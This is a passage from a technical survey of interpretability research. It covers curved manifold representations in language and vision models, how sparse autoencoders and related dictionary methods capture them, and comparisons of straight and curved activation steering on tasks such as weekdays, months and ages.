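where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the directions, and f₁ and f₂ increase with the size of the number. The two directions define a plane, and replacing only the position in this plane was almost as effective as replacing the whole activation.

A straight boundary across the plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. The model nevertheless makes the comparison in two stages. Six neurons in layer 14 each respond to a limited range of numbers, and some of them compare the two numbers only within that range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results, respond positively whenever the second number is larger, over the whole range of numbers, and write the result along one direction. Holding the twelve neurons fixed greatly reduced the effect of replacing the position in the plane.

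In the table, changing the whole activation worked only 7% of the time, even though it includes the single direction that worked 94% of the time. Something else in the activation must therefore counteract the change. The researchers trained that single direction to switch the answer, so its success may overstate its normal role. The direction for the second number is better evidence because it is the leading principal component, and the researchers didn't train it to have any effect.

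The same approach extends to three numbers. At each number, the model records whether that number is the largest so far, and a later attention head uses these records to find the right position. The evidence is weaker here because some replacements changed the scores of the possible answers without changing the model's answer. In both versions, the experiments show that the straight directions are enough to control the comparison, but not that the model would fail without them.

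### Separating order from identity

If a line is enough for comparison, the rest of the curve may have another function. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) explored this in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* with a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. The network's task is to read a list of numbers between 1 and 1,000 and output the largest so far at each step. For 5, 2, 9 it should output 5, 5, 9. It has a trainable vector Eᵢ for each number, one attention step that compares these vectors by their dot products, and a linear output layer.

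Suppose the current number is q and the largest so far is m. The network has to attend to m more than to any smaller number, including q itself, which requires

E_q · E_m > E_q · E_q

This is possible only if E_m is longer than E_q, so larger numbers need longer vectors. The researchers prove that a single ray from the origin is the most economical solution for a given margin between neighbouring numbers. But all the vectors on a ray point the same way, so an output layer without constant terms would give the same answer for every number. The network needs something besides the ray to identify the number it has selected.

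That extra part doesn't have to be curved. The vectors (aᵢ, 1), with aᵢ increasing, lie on a straight line that misses the origin. If the output vector for number j is (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²), its score for number i is aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)², which is highest when j = i. So a network can both compare and identify numbers represented on a straight line.

The trained networks learned a curve. Its leading principal component explained 70% of the variance and increased almost perfectly with the number, and the remaining components formed loops. Hindupur and colleagues then replaced the leading component and the remaining components separately. Suppose the list contains 300, and they replace one of these parts of its vector with the same part of the vector for 700. If the leading component controls the comparison, replacing it should make the network select this item as if it were 700 but report "300", even after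 a 500 appears. If the remaining components control identification, replacing them should make the network report "700" until the 500 appears, and then "500".

Replacing the leading component made the network select the altered item at 40% of the relevant positions and changed the number it reported at under 1%. Replacing the rest changed the reported number at 92% of positions and the selection at under 3%. The 40% is low mainly because the network's attention isn't sharp enough when two numbers are close. Similar replacements along other directions had no effect, but they were also much smaller, so the difference may be partly due to the size of the change rather than its direction.

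The researchers contrast a "crystal-like" view, in which a network uses the whole shape and an intervention has to preserve it, with a "clay-like" view, in which different operations use different parts. Results from their network support the clay-like view and show that a probe can predict a value accurately without closely matching the direction that controls a computation. A linear probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.98, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction that controls the comparison.

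In another version, the researchers made attention depend on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product. The dominant straight direction disappeared, and the leading component accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. When they instead changed the output layer so that a ray could have identified the numbers, the loops remained. So the way the network compares numbers explains the straight part, but the need to identify them doesn't fully explain the curved part. The network has no MLPs and learned only this task, so the study shows that such a division is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

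### What the operation requires

Whether a model needs a curved representation seems to depend more on the operation than on the concept. A line is enough for deciding which of two numbers is larger, because the model needs only their order. But a boundary head in Haiku has to detect a particular difference using a dot product, and a line can't produce the necessary peak. When Haiku later checks whether a word is longer than the space left, it is again comparing two quantities, and the representation is again nearly straight. To add numbers, a model has to distinguish the exact total from its neighbours, and circles with short periods do this better than a line.

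This pattern comes from a handful of tasks in different models, and the explanation came after the results. The most direct comparison within one model is in GPT-J, where circles restored most of the model's performance on addition but did no better than a polynomial on division by 5. The months in Llama complicate the pattern further, because the model adds using circles for numbers, not the circle that appears in a plot of the months. To show that a network computes with a particular curve, researchers therefore have to find the operation that reads it, and the result may not hold for other tasks.

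## What sparse autoencoders recover from curved structure

Researchers who already knew which quantity to plot found most of the curves described so far. An SAE can be trained without this knowledge, but its dictionary contains only straight directions. It can still reconstruct curved activations, and how it divides a curve among its atoms depends largely on how many can be active at once.

### Straight atoms on a circle

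Three atoms at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 in a plane exactly if two atoms may be active at once, because each point lies between two neighbouring atoms. The point at 60°, for example, is the sum of the atoms at 0° and 120°, each at strength 1. Two atoms in total could reconstruct only the arc between them, because strengths can't be negative.

If only one atom may be active, an SAE does best by picking the nearest atom and scaling it. A point at angle φ from that atom then has error sin φ. With seven evenly spaced atoms, φ can be as large as 25.7°, so errors reach 0.43. Keeping every error below 0.05 takes 63 atoms.

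Extra atoms can help even when two may be active at once, if the training loss penalizes their total strength. With three atoms, the point at 60° needs a total strength of 2. With eight atoms, the largest total needed anywhere on the circle is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on this circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of atoms, each active on a short arc.

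### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In **compact capture**, a small fixed group of atoms spans the flat space that contains the manifold. The same group is active at every point, and only the strengths change.
- In **shattering**, each atom is active on its own patch of the manifold, with little overlap between patches.
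- In **dilution**, several atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of atoms is much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold needs.

They call the second and third "tiling" and compare it to place cells in an animal's brain, each of which fires when the animal is in one part of a room.

Their main theorem gives conditions for compact capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat space, and k dictionary atoms span exactly that space. Suppose also that the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. If the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is small, those k atoms alone reconstruct every point with an error of about the same order.

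The theorem assumes that a suitable group exists, so it doesn't explain when training would produce one. It also concerns an idealised procedure for choosing strengths, which can be negative, rather than a trained encoder. The three atoms in the example above don't meet its conditions, because there is one atom too many and each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on artificial data. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments, and placed these 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms. They then measured how much of each manifold they could rebuild using only as many atoms as it has dimensions.

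This score was highest when about four atoms could be active. With a much higher limit, many redundant atoms were active at each point, as in dilution. But even at the best score, the manifolds can't have been fully captured, because four of them together occupy about ten dimensions on average and would take about ten active atoms to capture.

### Diluted manifolds in Llama

To see which of these happens in a language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations.

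For each of several concepts, such as temperature, age and colour, the researchers picked the most useful SAE atoms one at a time and tracked how much of the manifold they could rebuild. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, the reconstruction levelled off only after they had picked many more atoms than the number of dimensions the manifold needs, and they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

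Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, shows an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. Each label is reasonable, but neither shows that the atoms belong to a single scale.

Years produced a more complicated pattern. The researchers plotted each atom's strength against the year, a plot neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Some atoms covered about a decade. Others responded to the last digit, peaking every ten years. Those peaks fit the period-10 circles that other researchers found for numbers, but tokenization may be a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 splits "1987" into "198" and "7", and the researchers recorded activations at the last token, so an atom that peaks in 1977, 1987 and 1997 may partly be responding to the token "7".

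### Finding the atoms that belong together

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, we need a way to find those atoms without knowing the concept in advance. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and discard the strengths, recording only sᵢ = 1 if atom i is active and sᵢ = −1 if it isn't.
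2. Fit a model in which the probability of a pattern of active atoms is proportional to exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ). The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between atoms i and j.
3. Group atoms that have strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
4. Check with PCA that a few components explain most of the variation within each group.
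5. Project the activations onto the space that the group's atoms span, and plot them.

A coupling of 0.5 means that switching atom j on multiplies the odds of atom i being active by e², or about 7.4, if all other atoms stay fixed. A coupling of −0.5 divides the odds by the same factor. Holding the other atoms fixed matters because two atoms can be correlated just because both are coupled to a third. Atoms for "snow" and "ticket prices" might often be active together in texts about skiing, but their coupling could be zero once the model includes an atom for skiing.

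The sign of the couplings should also indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Couplings are positive between atoms that capture the manifold compactly, because these atoms are active together, and negative between atoms that shatter it, because these are rarely active together. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups harder to separate.

On one of the Llama SAEs, the method found separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which the researchers had already identified using labels. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which orders scientific text by degree of measurement error and imprecision. They call this a manifold of epistemic uncertainty. The evidence for it is the plot of the group, and the researchers present the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

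Engels and colleagues had used a simpler method, grouping atoms by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is unreliable, because atoms that capture a manifold compactly may be perpendicular, and atoms that tile it can point in very different directions. With seven atoms evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but atoms three places apart have one of −0.90. Grouping by direction can still work if it links each atom to its neighbours in a chain, which may be why Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle.

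The direct comparison of the two approaches is small. It used nine atoms, the three most useful for each of three concepts, and tested which measures grouped them correctly. Direction and the correlation between strengths both failed. The Ising couplings succeeded, but so did the probability that one atom is active given that another is, which is much easier to compute.

Grouping atoms after training has worked less well for others. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) mention in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on vision models "without great success". Goodfire also doubts that grouping after training is the most efficient approach, and its researchers have since built dictionaries whose basic unit has more than one dimension.

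### Dictionaries made of blocks

A block-sparse featurizer replaces each atom with a block of b directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write an activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates, which may be negative. In the simplest version, only the k blocks with the longest z_g are active. The length of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position within the concept. The unit circle then needs a single block of two directions, with z_g = (cos θ, sin θ).

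The researchers tested three versions on artificial sums of manifolds. The best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for the best-matching atom of an ordinary SAE. This comparison is hard on the SAE, because no single direction can explain more than half the variance of a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram made a fairer comparison by also grouping the SAE's atoms after training. Their data had 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, and the table shows the average share of variance explained:

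| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE atoms, grouped by two methods | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Blocks of three directions | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping recovers much of the difference when features are independent, but when they are dependent it can merge features that merely occur together. The blocks do equally well in both cases.

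The true structure of real activations is unknown, so Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe them to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits partly because there are fewer active items to list. Choosing 20 blocks of three directions each out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, whereas choosing the same number of directions as 60 separate atoms out of 30,000 takes about 620. However, each active block needs several coordinates, while an active atom needs only one strength. In DINOv3, a vision model, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. Blocks of up to 16 directions still used only about three on average.

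This result is stronger evidence for units with several dimensions than for curves. A three-dimensional block could contain a sphere or three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of the second kind in their artificial data.

The most convincing example of curved structure comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known neurons that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to curves facing a narrow range of directions, and SAE atoms do the same with fewer gaps in the directions covered. Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds to curves facing any direction. As they rotated an artificial curve through 360°, the block's output traced a closed loop. Waves with one, two and three cycles per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The two-cycle wave is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which would explain why some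 of the neurons respond equally to both.

Blocks can also split a manifold. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers on the same data with different random seeds, and in each run some features needed two blocks, usually almost perpendicular. Which features split varied from run to run, and each one fitted into a single block in at least one run. Using exactly as many blocks as features didn't help. They reduced the splitting by allowing only the stronger of the overlapping blocks to be active, so that one block eventually captured the whole feature. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Their attempts to mix blocks of different sizes all failed, and in real vision models most features were still spread over several blocks. A more recent method, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), uses the objects in images to guide what each group of directions learns.

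Even when its units have several dimensions, a method also needs to be able to add them together. *Structuring Sparsity* also tested MFA, which treats each activation as coming from one of many flat regions. MFA is a poor fit for an activation that contains both a weekday and a colour, because it needs 70 regions to cover every pair of seven days and ten colours. A method that adds its units needs only one for days and one for colours. MFA explained 38% of the variance in the artificial manifolds, and 88% once the researchers changed it to add its regions together.

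### Quadratic features

Another approach keeps one number per feature but lets it depend on products of the activation's coordinates. In an ordinary SAE, the strength of a feature depends on a weighted sum w·x. In a bilinear autoencoder it is a quadratic formula, such as a weighted sum of squares:

z = c₁(w₁·x)² + c₂(w₂·x)² + …

For the unit circle, z = x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at every point, so one feature responds to the whole circle. We find the position on the circle by projecting the activation onto the directions w₁ and w₂, which come from the weights. The autoencoder reconstructs all the products xᵢxⱼ instead of x itself, and these products are the same for x and −x, so it can't distinguish an activation from its negative.

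A feature like this shows where to look for a shape but doesn't identify it. The formula x₁² + x₂² responds just as well to seven separate spokes, or to two unrelated straight features along the axes, so the researchers still have to plot the activations and identify the shape by eye.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) inspected about 50 candidates from a small Qwen model. Most of the concepts looked straight, with one or a few directions sticking out of a cloud, but roughly half of the candidates had some further non-linear structure, such as an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. They chose candidates that were likely to have several dimensions, so half is probably too high an estimate for features in general.

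A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), compared features made from a single square, from a few squares, and from any number of them. Reconstruction improved with each step. This is only mild evidence for curved features, because each version includes the previous one as a special case, so it should fit at least as well. Most of the features made from a few squares needed no more than five dimensions. Some were clusters, such as one for each token in "U.S.", or cones around a single line, rather than curves. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing these features changes the model's behaviour.

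### Do manifolds use up the dictionary?

If an SAE can always reduce its loss by adding atoms to a common manifold, it may never represent rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as an allocation problem. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and its loss falls as n^−β when it is given n atoms. The best dictionary divides its N atoms among the features to minimise the total loss.

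An on/off feature needs only one atom, so if all features are on/off, N atoms recover N features. With manifolds, the number recovered still grows in proportion to N if β is larger than α, because the loss on each manifold falls quickly. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large recovers only five times as many features. Even one manifold can greatly reduce the number recovered. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were on/off, and 100 million atoms recovered only 3 million features.

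Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this situation. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often atoms are active in Google's SAEs for the Gemma models. But those frequencies fall as i^−0.57 or i^−0.74, which would make α negative by the paper's formula. Atoms also may not correspond one to one with features, as Michaud and colleagues point out.

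Their strongest evidence against the problem comes from varying a feature's strength. All the points on their first spheres were at distance 1 from the centre. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra atoms once they had about two per dimension, or four for a circle, which is enough for one atom in each direction along each axis. Real features also vary in strength, and the weekday representation is closer to a cone than a circle.

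The reason may be that these SAEs switch an atom on only when a weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold. For an atom to respond only within 30° of its direction on a circle of radius 1, the threshold has to be 0.87. At radius 2, the same atom responds up to 64° away, and at radius 0.5 it never responds. An atom therefore can't cover the same narrow arc at every radius. SAEs that keep the k largest atom strengths should be less affected, because doubling an activation roughly doubles every strength without changing their order. Michaud and colleagues tested only SAEs with thresholds.

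They also looked for crowded atoms in the Gemma SAEs, since thousands of atoms on one small manifold would have to point in almost the same directions. In some of these SAEs, only 10 to 100 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, none of those neighbours was ever active. So there is little sign of extreme tiling in language models, although the milder dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama could still occur.

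### Why features split and change

Peng and colleagues think that SAE atoms split, and change from one random seed to the next, because dictionaries are too small or allow too few active atoms. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the instability to manifolds, which an SAE can tile in many equally good ways. If we rotate seven atoms around a circle by 20°, we get a different dictionary with exactly the same errors. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

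| Change | If atoms approximate straight features | If atoms tile a curve |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Common atoms stay the same and rare ones may change | Even common atoms may move along the curve |
| Larger dictionary | A broad atom may split, but later returns | Atoms cover shorter stretches, and no broad atom has to return |
| More active atoms allowed | Splitting becomes less common | A few atoms may be enough to cover the whole curve |

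Any dictionaries that rebuild the same activations well must preserve the same arrangement of points, even if their individual features differ. Bhalla and colleagues found that the atoms of different SAEs generally matched poorly, but that the SAEs agreed closely on how points are arranged along a given manifold. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual features agreed by 15–50%, while the spaces they spanned agreed by over 90% when the penalties were similar. We would expect this kind of agreement even if all the true features were straight and each SAE had mixed them differently, so it is weaker evidence for manifolds than it seems.

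Peng and colleagues' matching tests don't settle the matter either. Their threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, allows an angle of up to 45°. If two SAEs each place seven atoms evenly around a circle, the atoms can always be paired so that each pair is at most 25.7° apart, a similarity of 0.90, so every atom would have a match. A larger SAE with a finer tiling would also contain a match for every atom of the smaller one. Atoms that persist as the dictionary grows are therefore compatible with tiling, at least for curves with few dimensions.

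The return of broad atoms is better evidence for the atomic theory, because tiling gives no reason to expect it. But Peng and colleagues looked for it only in hierarchies, so we don't know from their work what happens with months or colours. The atomic theory could be right for some concepts and tiling for others.

To test whether SAE atoms recover a fixed set of straight features or tile a curve in activation space, one could train many SAEs with different seeds on activations that represent a continuous quantity, such as the direction of a curve in an image, and record where each atom responds most strongly. These peaks should appear in the same places every time if the features are fixed and the dictionary is large enough, but they should move from one seed to the next if the atoms tile a curve. The positions of the peaks would be more informative than their widths, since atoms may stop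 getting narrower after the first few.

Weekdays and months are unsuitable for this test because their names would keep the peaks in the same places under either explanation. Uneven data could also fix their positions. For example, photographs contain many horizontal and vertical edges, so the researchers would have to train the SAEs on images in which every direction is equally common.

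## Straight and curved paths for steering

Standard steering adds the same vector to every activation. This makes sense if a given change in a concept is the same movement from every starting point, but on a circle the direction depends on the starting point. On the weekday circle used earlier, with radius 1 and Monday at 0°, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday's point, (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, a day earlier instead of a day later.

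*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of models that turn text into images, gives a formula that covers both straight and curved steering. Let e(x) be the position of activation x along a learned path, and let γ(z) be the point at position z. Steering by an amount α then means

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

Steering along a straight path, γ(z) = c + zw, adds the same vector αw to every x, as in standard steering, but if the path bends, the added vector depends on where x starts.

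We can also steer in a straight line from the centroid of a starting value to the centroid of a target. This ends in the right place but can pass through regions where natural activations are rare. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is in such a region, 0.22 radii from the circle's center. The seven days are between 0.81 and 1.22 radii from that midpoint, so it doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

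### Three measures of distance

Wurgaft and colleagues treat choosing a steering path as choosing how to measure distance. A metric G assigns a matrix G(h) to each activation h, and a small step v from h has length √(vᵀG(h)v). The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps, and steering follows the shortest path from the start to the target.

The flat metric is G(h) = I, the identity matrix. It gives every step its ordinary Euclidean length, so the shortest path is a straight line.

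The density metric makes steps longer where natural activations are rare:

G(h) = I / (a·e^(−E(h)) + b)

The energy E(h) is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability density at h, so e^(−E(h)) is large where activations are common. The positive constants a and b set the contrast between common and rare regions. Suppose a = 0.99, b = 0.01, and e^(−E(h)) is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 elsewhere. Steps off the circle then count as ten times as long as steps on it. The route from Monday to Thursday has length 2.69 around the circle and about 19.5 straight across, so the shortest path is curved.

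This result depends on activations filling the whole circle. If they instead form seven tiny clusters, every route crosses mostly empty space. The path made of short straight lines from each day to the next has a length of about 26, and the direct line is again the shortest path. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes the weekday activations as seven clusters arranged in a circle. In the language-model experiments, the researchers steered along a curve fitted through the centroids instead of computing this metric, so the path between clusters came from the fitting method.

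The third metric measures a step by its effect on the output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g(F(h)) J(h) + εI

F maps an activation to the model's output probabilities, and J(h) is the table of F's derivatives at h. The matrix g measures distance between output distributions. The small number ε gives steps that don't change the output a nonzero length. Mathematicians call this way of measuring distance a pullback metric because it carries a distance on the outputs back to the activations.

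For g, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. If the model is choosing between two days and gives one probability p, a small change in the log-odds has a length proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The same change is therefore 3.6 times as long when p is 50% as when p is 98%.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, credit Arvanitidis and colleagues, among others, with using pullback metrics in generative models in 2018. In those models, the distance between two internal codes depends on how much the generated data changes between them.

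Park and colleagues' causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, is a closely related measure. In their practical version, the squared length of a step v in the final activation is the variance of its dot products with the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary. Unlike Euclidean length, this length is unaffected by the stretching of coordinates described earlier.

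If we ignore the final normalising step, the pullback metric at the last layer uses the same variance but weights each word by its current probability, so it changes from one activation to another. The causal inner product weights all words equally, so it is the same everywhere. Using it can change which direction we choose for a concept, but the shortest paths are still straight lines.

A better metric can improve steering even without a curved path. *FishBack* (2026) uses a pullback metric to choose a steering direction for three changes of verb form, such as from "run" to "running". When all methods changed the verb form by the same amount, steering in the pullback direction disturbed the rest of the output less than every other method tested, including the same method with a flat metric.

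*Curveball Steering* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence against flat space. It uses small generative networks trained on activations to measure the ratio of the distance along the learned surface to the straight-line distance. This ratio was well above 1 in many regions. But a path along a surface can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and errors in a flat region can only raise it. The ratio also depends on how accurately the networks learned the surface.

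### Steering between days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues tested curved steering in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and people's ages. They collected activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, reduced them to their 64 leading principal components, and averaged them over questions with the same correct answer. They then fitted a cubic spline through these averages.

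The researchers fitted a second curve, which they call the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs, using the square roots of the probabilities of the possible answers. For weekdays this curve is also a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours.

The first two columns of numbers in this table show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, so lower numbers are better:

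| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, curved steering | Straying, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look. If we put the 91 ages in a random order and drew both curves in that order, distance along each curve would still grow with the number of ages passed, so the two distances would still correlate strongly. The comparison also favours the activation curve, because it compares straight-line distances between activations with distances along the output curve.

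For each pair of values, the researchers steered the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer became Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, the probability tended to jump between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any of the possible answers.

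A path's score is the sum of −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) over its 50 steps, where p is the output at each step and q is the closest distribution on the output curve. Each term is 0 if p and q are identical. Curved steering scored 2.8 times lower on average. But even the straight paths between weekdays averaged only about 0.019 per step, which corresponds to a 98% overlap between p and q, so straight steering can't have been far from natural outputs for most of the way. For ages, the average overlap was about 76% for straight steering and 90% for curved.

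The two methods also replaced different amounts of the activation. Curved steering replaced only the 64 leading components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, erasing everything specific to the prompt. This loss could explain some of the straight path's unnatural outputs.

Oozeer and colleagues repeated the four tasks on an instruction-tuned version of the model and limited both paths to the same 64 components. The curved path's advantage almost disappeared. For weekdays, the straight path scored 0.1014 and the curved path 0.1011, where lower is better. This isn't a clean replication, because both paths reached the target day for only 29% of pairs. Months are a fairer test, since both paths reached the target for every pair. There the straight path did slightly better, scoring 0.112 against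 0.115.

They also steered with the pullback metric, which they computed directly for weekdays and approximated for all four tasks with a small network trained on differences between outputs. The two versions produced almost the same weekday paths and scored 0.0085, about a twelfth of the score for the straight line and the spline. The approximation also did better on months, but it did worse on letters and much worse on ages (0.53 against 0.19 for the straight line). It replaces the whole activation, and the researchers didn't test a straight line that does the same, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the path.

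A useful test that is missing would steer along straight segments from each day's centroid to the next. Like the spline, this path would pass through every centroid, so it should also produce Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order. If it scored as well as the spline, the benefit would come from visiting the intermediate days rather than from the curvature between them.

### From outputs back to activations

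Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, such as from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and could adjust 32 components. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the curve through the centroids, using an R² that equals 1 for a path exactly on that curve.

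The paths found by the search scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. Since the search didn't start on the curve, these scores are good evidence that activations near the curve are an easy way to produce the chosen outputs. But the chosen outputs included near-certainty about each intermediate day, so we would expect the weekday paths to pass near those days' centroids even if the days were seven separate states.

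The shortest path also depends on which outputs are allowed. If the model is nearly certain at both ends, the shortest Hellinger path from Monday to Thursday lowers the probability of Monday while raising that of Thursday. Going through Tuesday and Wednesday is three times as long. The direct jump is therefore shorter under the pullback metric, unless we restrict the outputs to the curve of natural ones, as the researchers do. In their experiment with a simulated car, they also tried a target without this restriction, and the search left the activation curve.

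Whether the longer route is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" has no obvious reason to make it answer "Tuesday" on the way. But for a quantity such as age, passing through the intermediate values lets us stop at one of them.

### A grid learned from the prompt and a simulated car

A model can learn the order of the days of the week from training text, but Wurgaft and colleagues found similar results for an order that the model could learn only from its prompt. They assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a list of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring points, and the model learned to predict which words could come next.

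The researchers fitted a two-dimensional surface to the centroids of the 25 points. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the predicted row while keeping the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. Straight steering jumped between distant points. Results were similar for a 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder. The model can't have learned these words' positions from its training data, so this is the best evidence that the method isn't limited to familiar sequences. But the grid points are still separate values, so the experiment doesn't test whether the surface between them means anything.

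Uncertainty can provide a second dimension too. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed a stack of circles. In the first three groups, moving around a circle still changed the day in order, and the model was less certain in each successive group.

The video model of a car in a valley is a more continuous test. Steering along the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a sudden jump, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly. Straight-line distances between activations had almost no correlation (0.06) with distances along the output curve. The activation curve bends back on itself, so the activations for the wall on the left and the goal on the right are close together, even though the wall and goal are far apart in the game.

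The reverse test is much weaker here because the researchers defined this model's "output" as a set of probabilities for the car's position, computed from the distances between an activation and points on the fitted curve. A search for activations that give the right probabilities is therefore bound to return to the curve. The decoded images don't have this problem.

### What curved steering requires

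Standard steering needs examples with and without a property, while curved steering needs labelled examples of many values and usually their order. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues could read the order from the angle in the first two principal components, but they had to supply it for letters and ages. The pullback method of Oozeer and colleagues needs a list of the possible answers, but no labels or order.

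It is unclear how to meet these requirements for behaviours such as refusing requests or flattering the user, which have no agreed list of values and can't be identified from a single next word. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they steered answers directly rather than the intermediate quantities that lead to them. The smooth transitions they found may not occur earlier in the network, since *Spokes, not a Ring* reports step-like responses to steering at layer 2.

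The case for a curved path is still strongest when the quantity being steered is truly continuous and straight steering has a measurable side effect. For example, Sarfati and colleagues found that steering the mean of a list of numbers along a straight path also widened the predicted spread.

### When straight steering fails

Most steering in practice targets broad behaviours, and nobody knows the shape of their representations. Braun looked for signs that predict when steering fails, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions. For each steering vector, Braun took the difference between activations for the answer that shows a behaviour and the answer that doesn't, and averaged it over 250 questions. Braun then tested on 500 new questions whether adding the vector raised the score of the answer that shows the behaviour relative to the other answer.

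The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they moved the scores the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Two measurements on the training activations predicted which datasets would do badly:

- Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector.
- Separability is the distance between the two groups' means along the steering direction, divided by their typical spread.

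Steering was stronger and more reliable when both were high. In the most steerable datasets, an individual difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector, so on average about half of its length lay along that vector. In the least steerable datasets, it was more than four times as long, so on average less than a quarter of its length did. The rest cancelled out when the differences were averaged.

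A circle would produce this kind of failure. The seven vectors that each move one weekday to the next add up to zero, so their average has no effect, even though each vector works for its own day.

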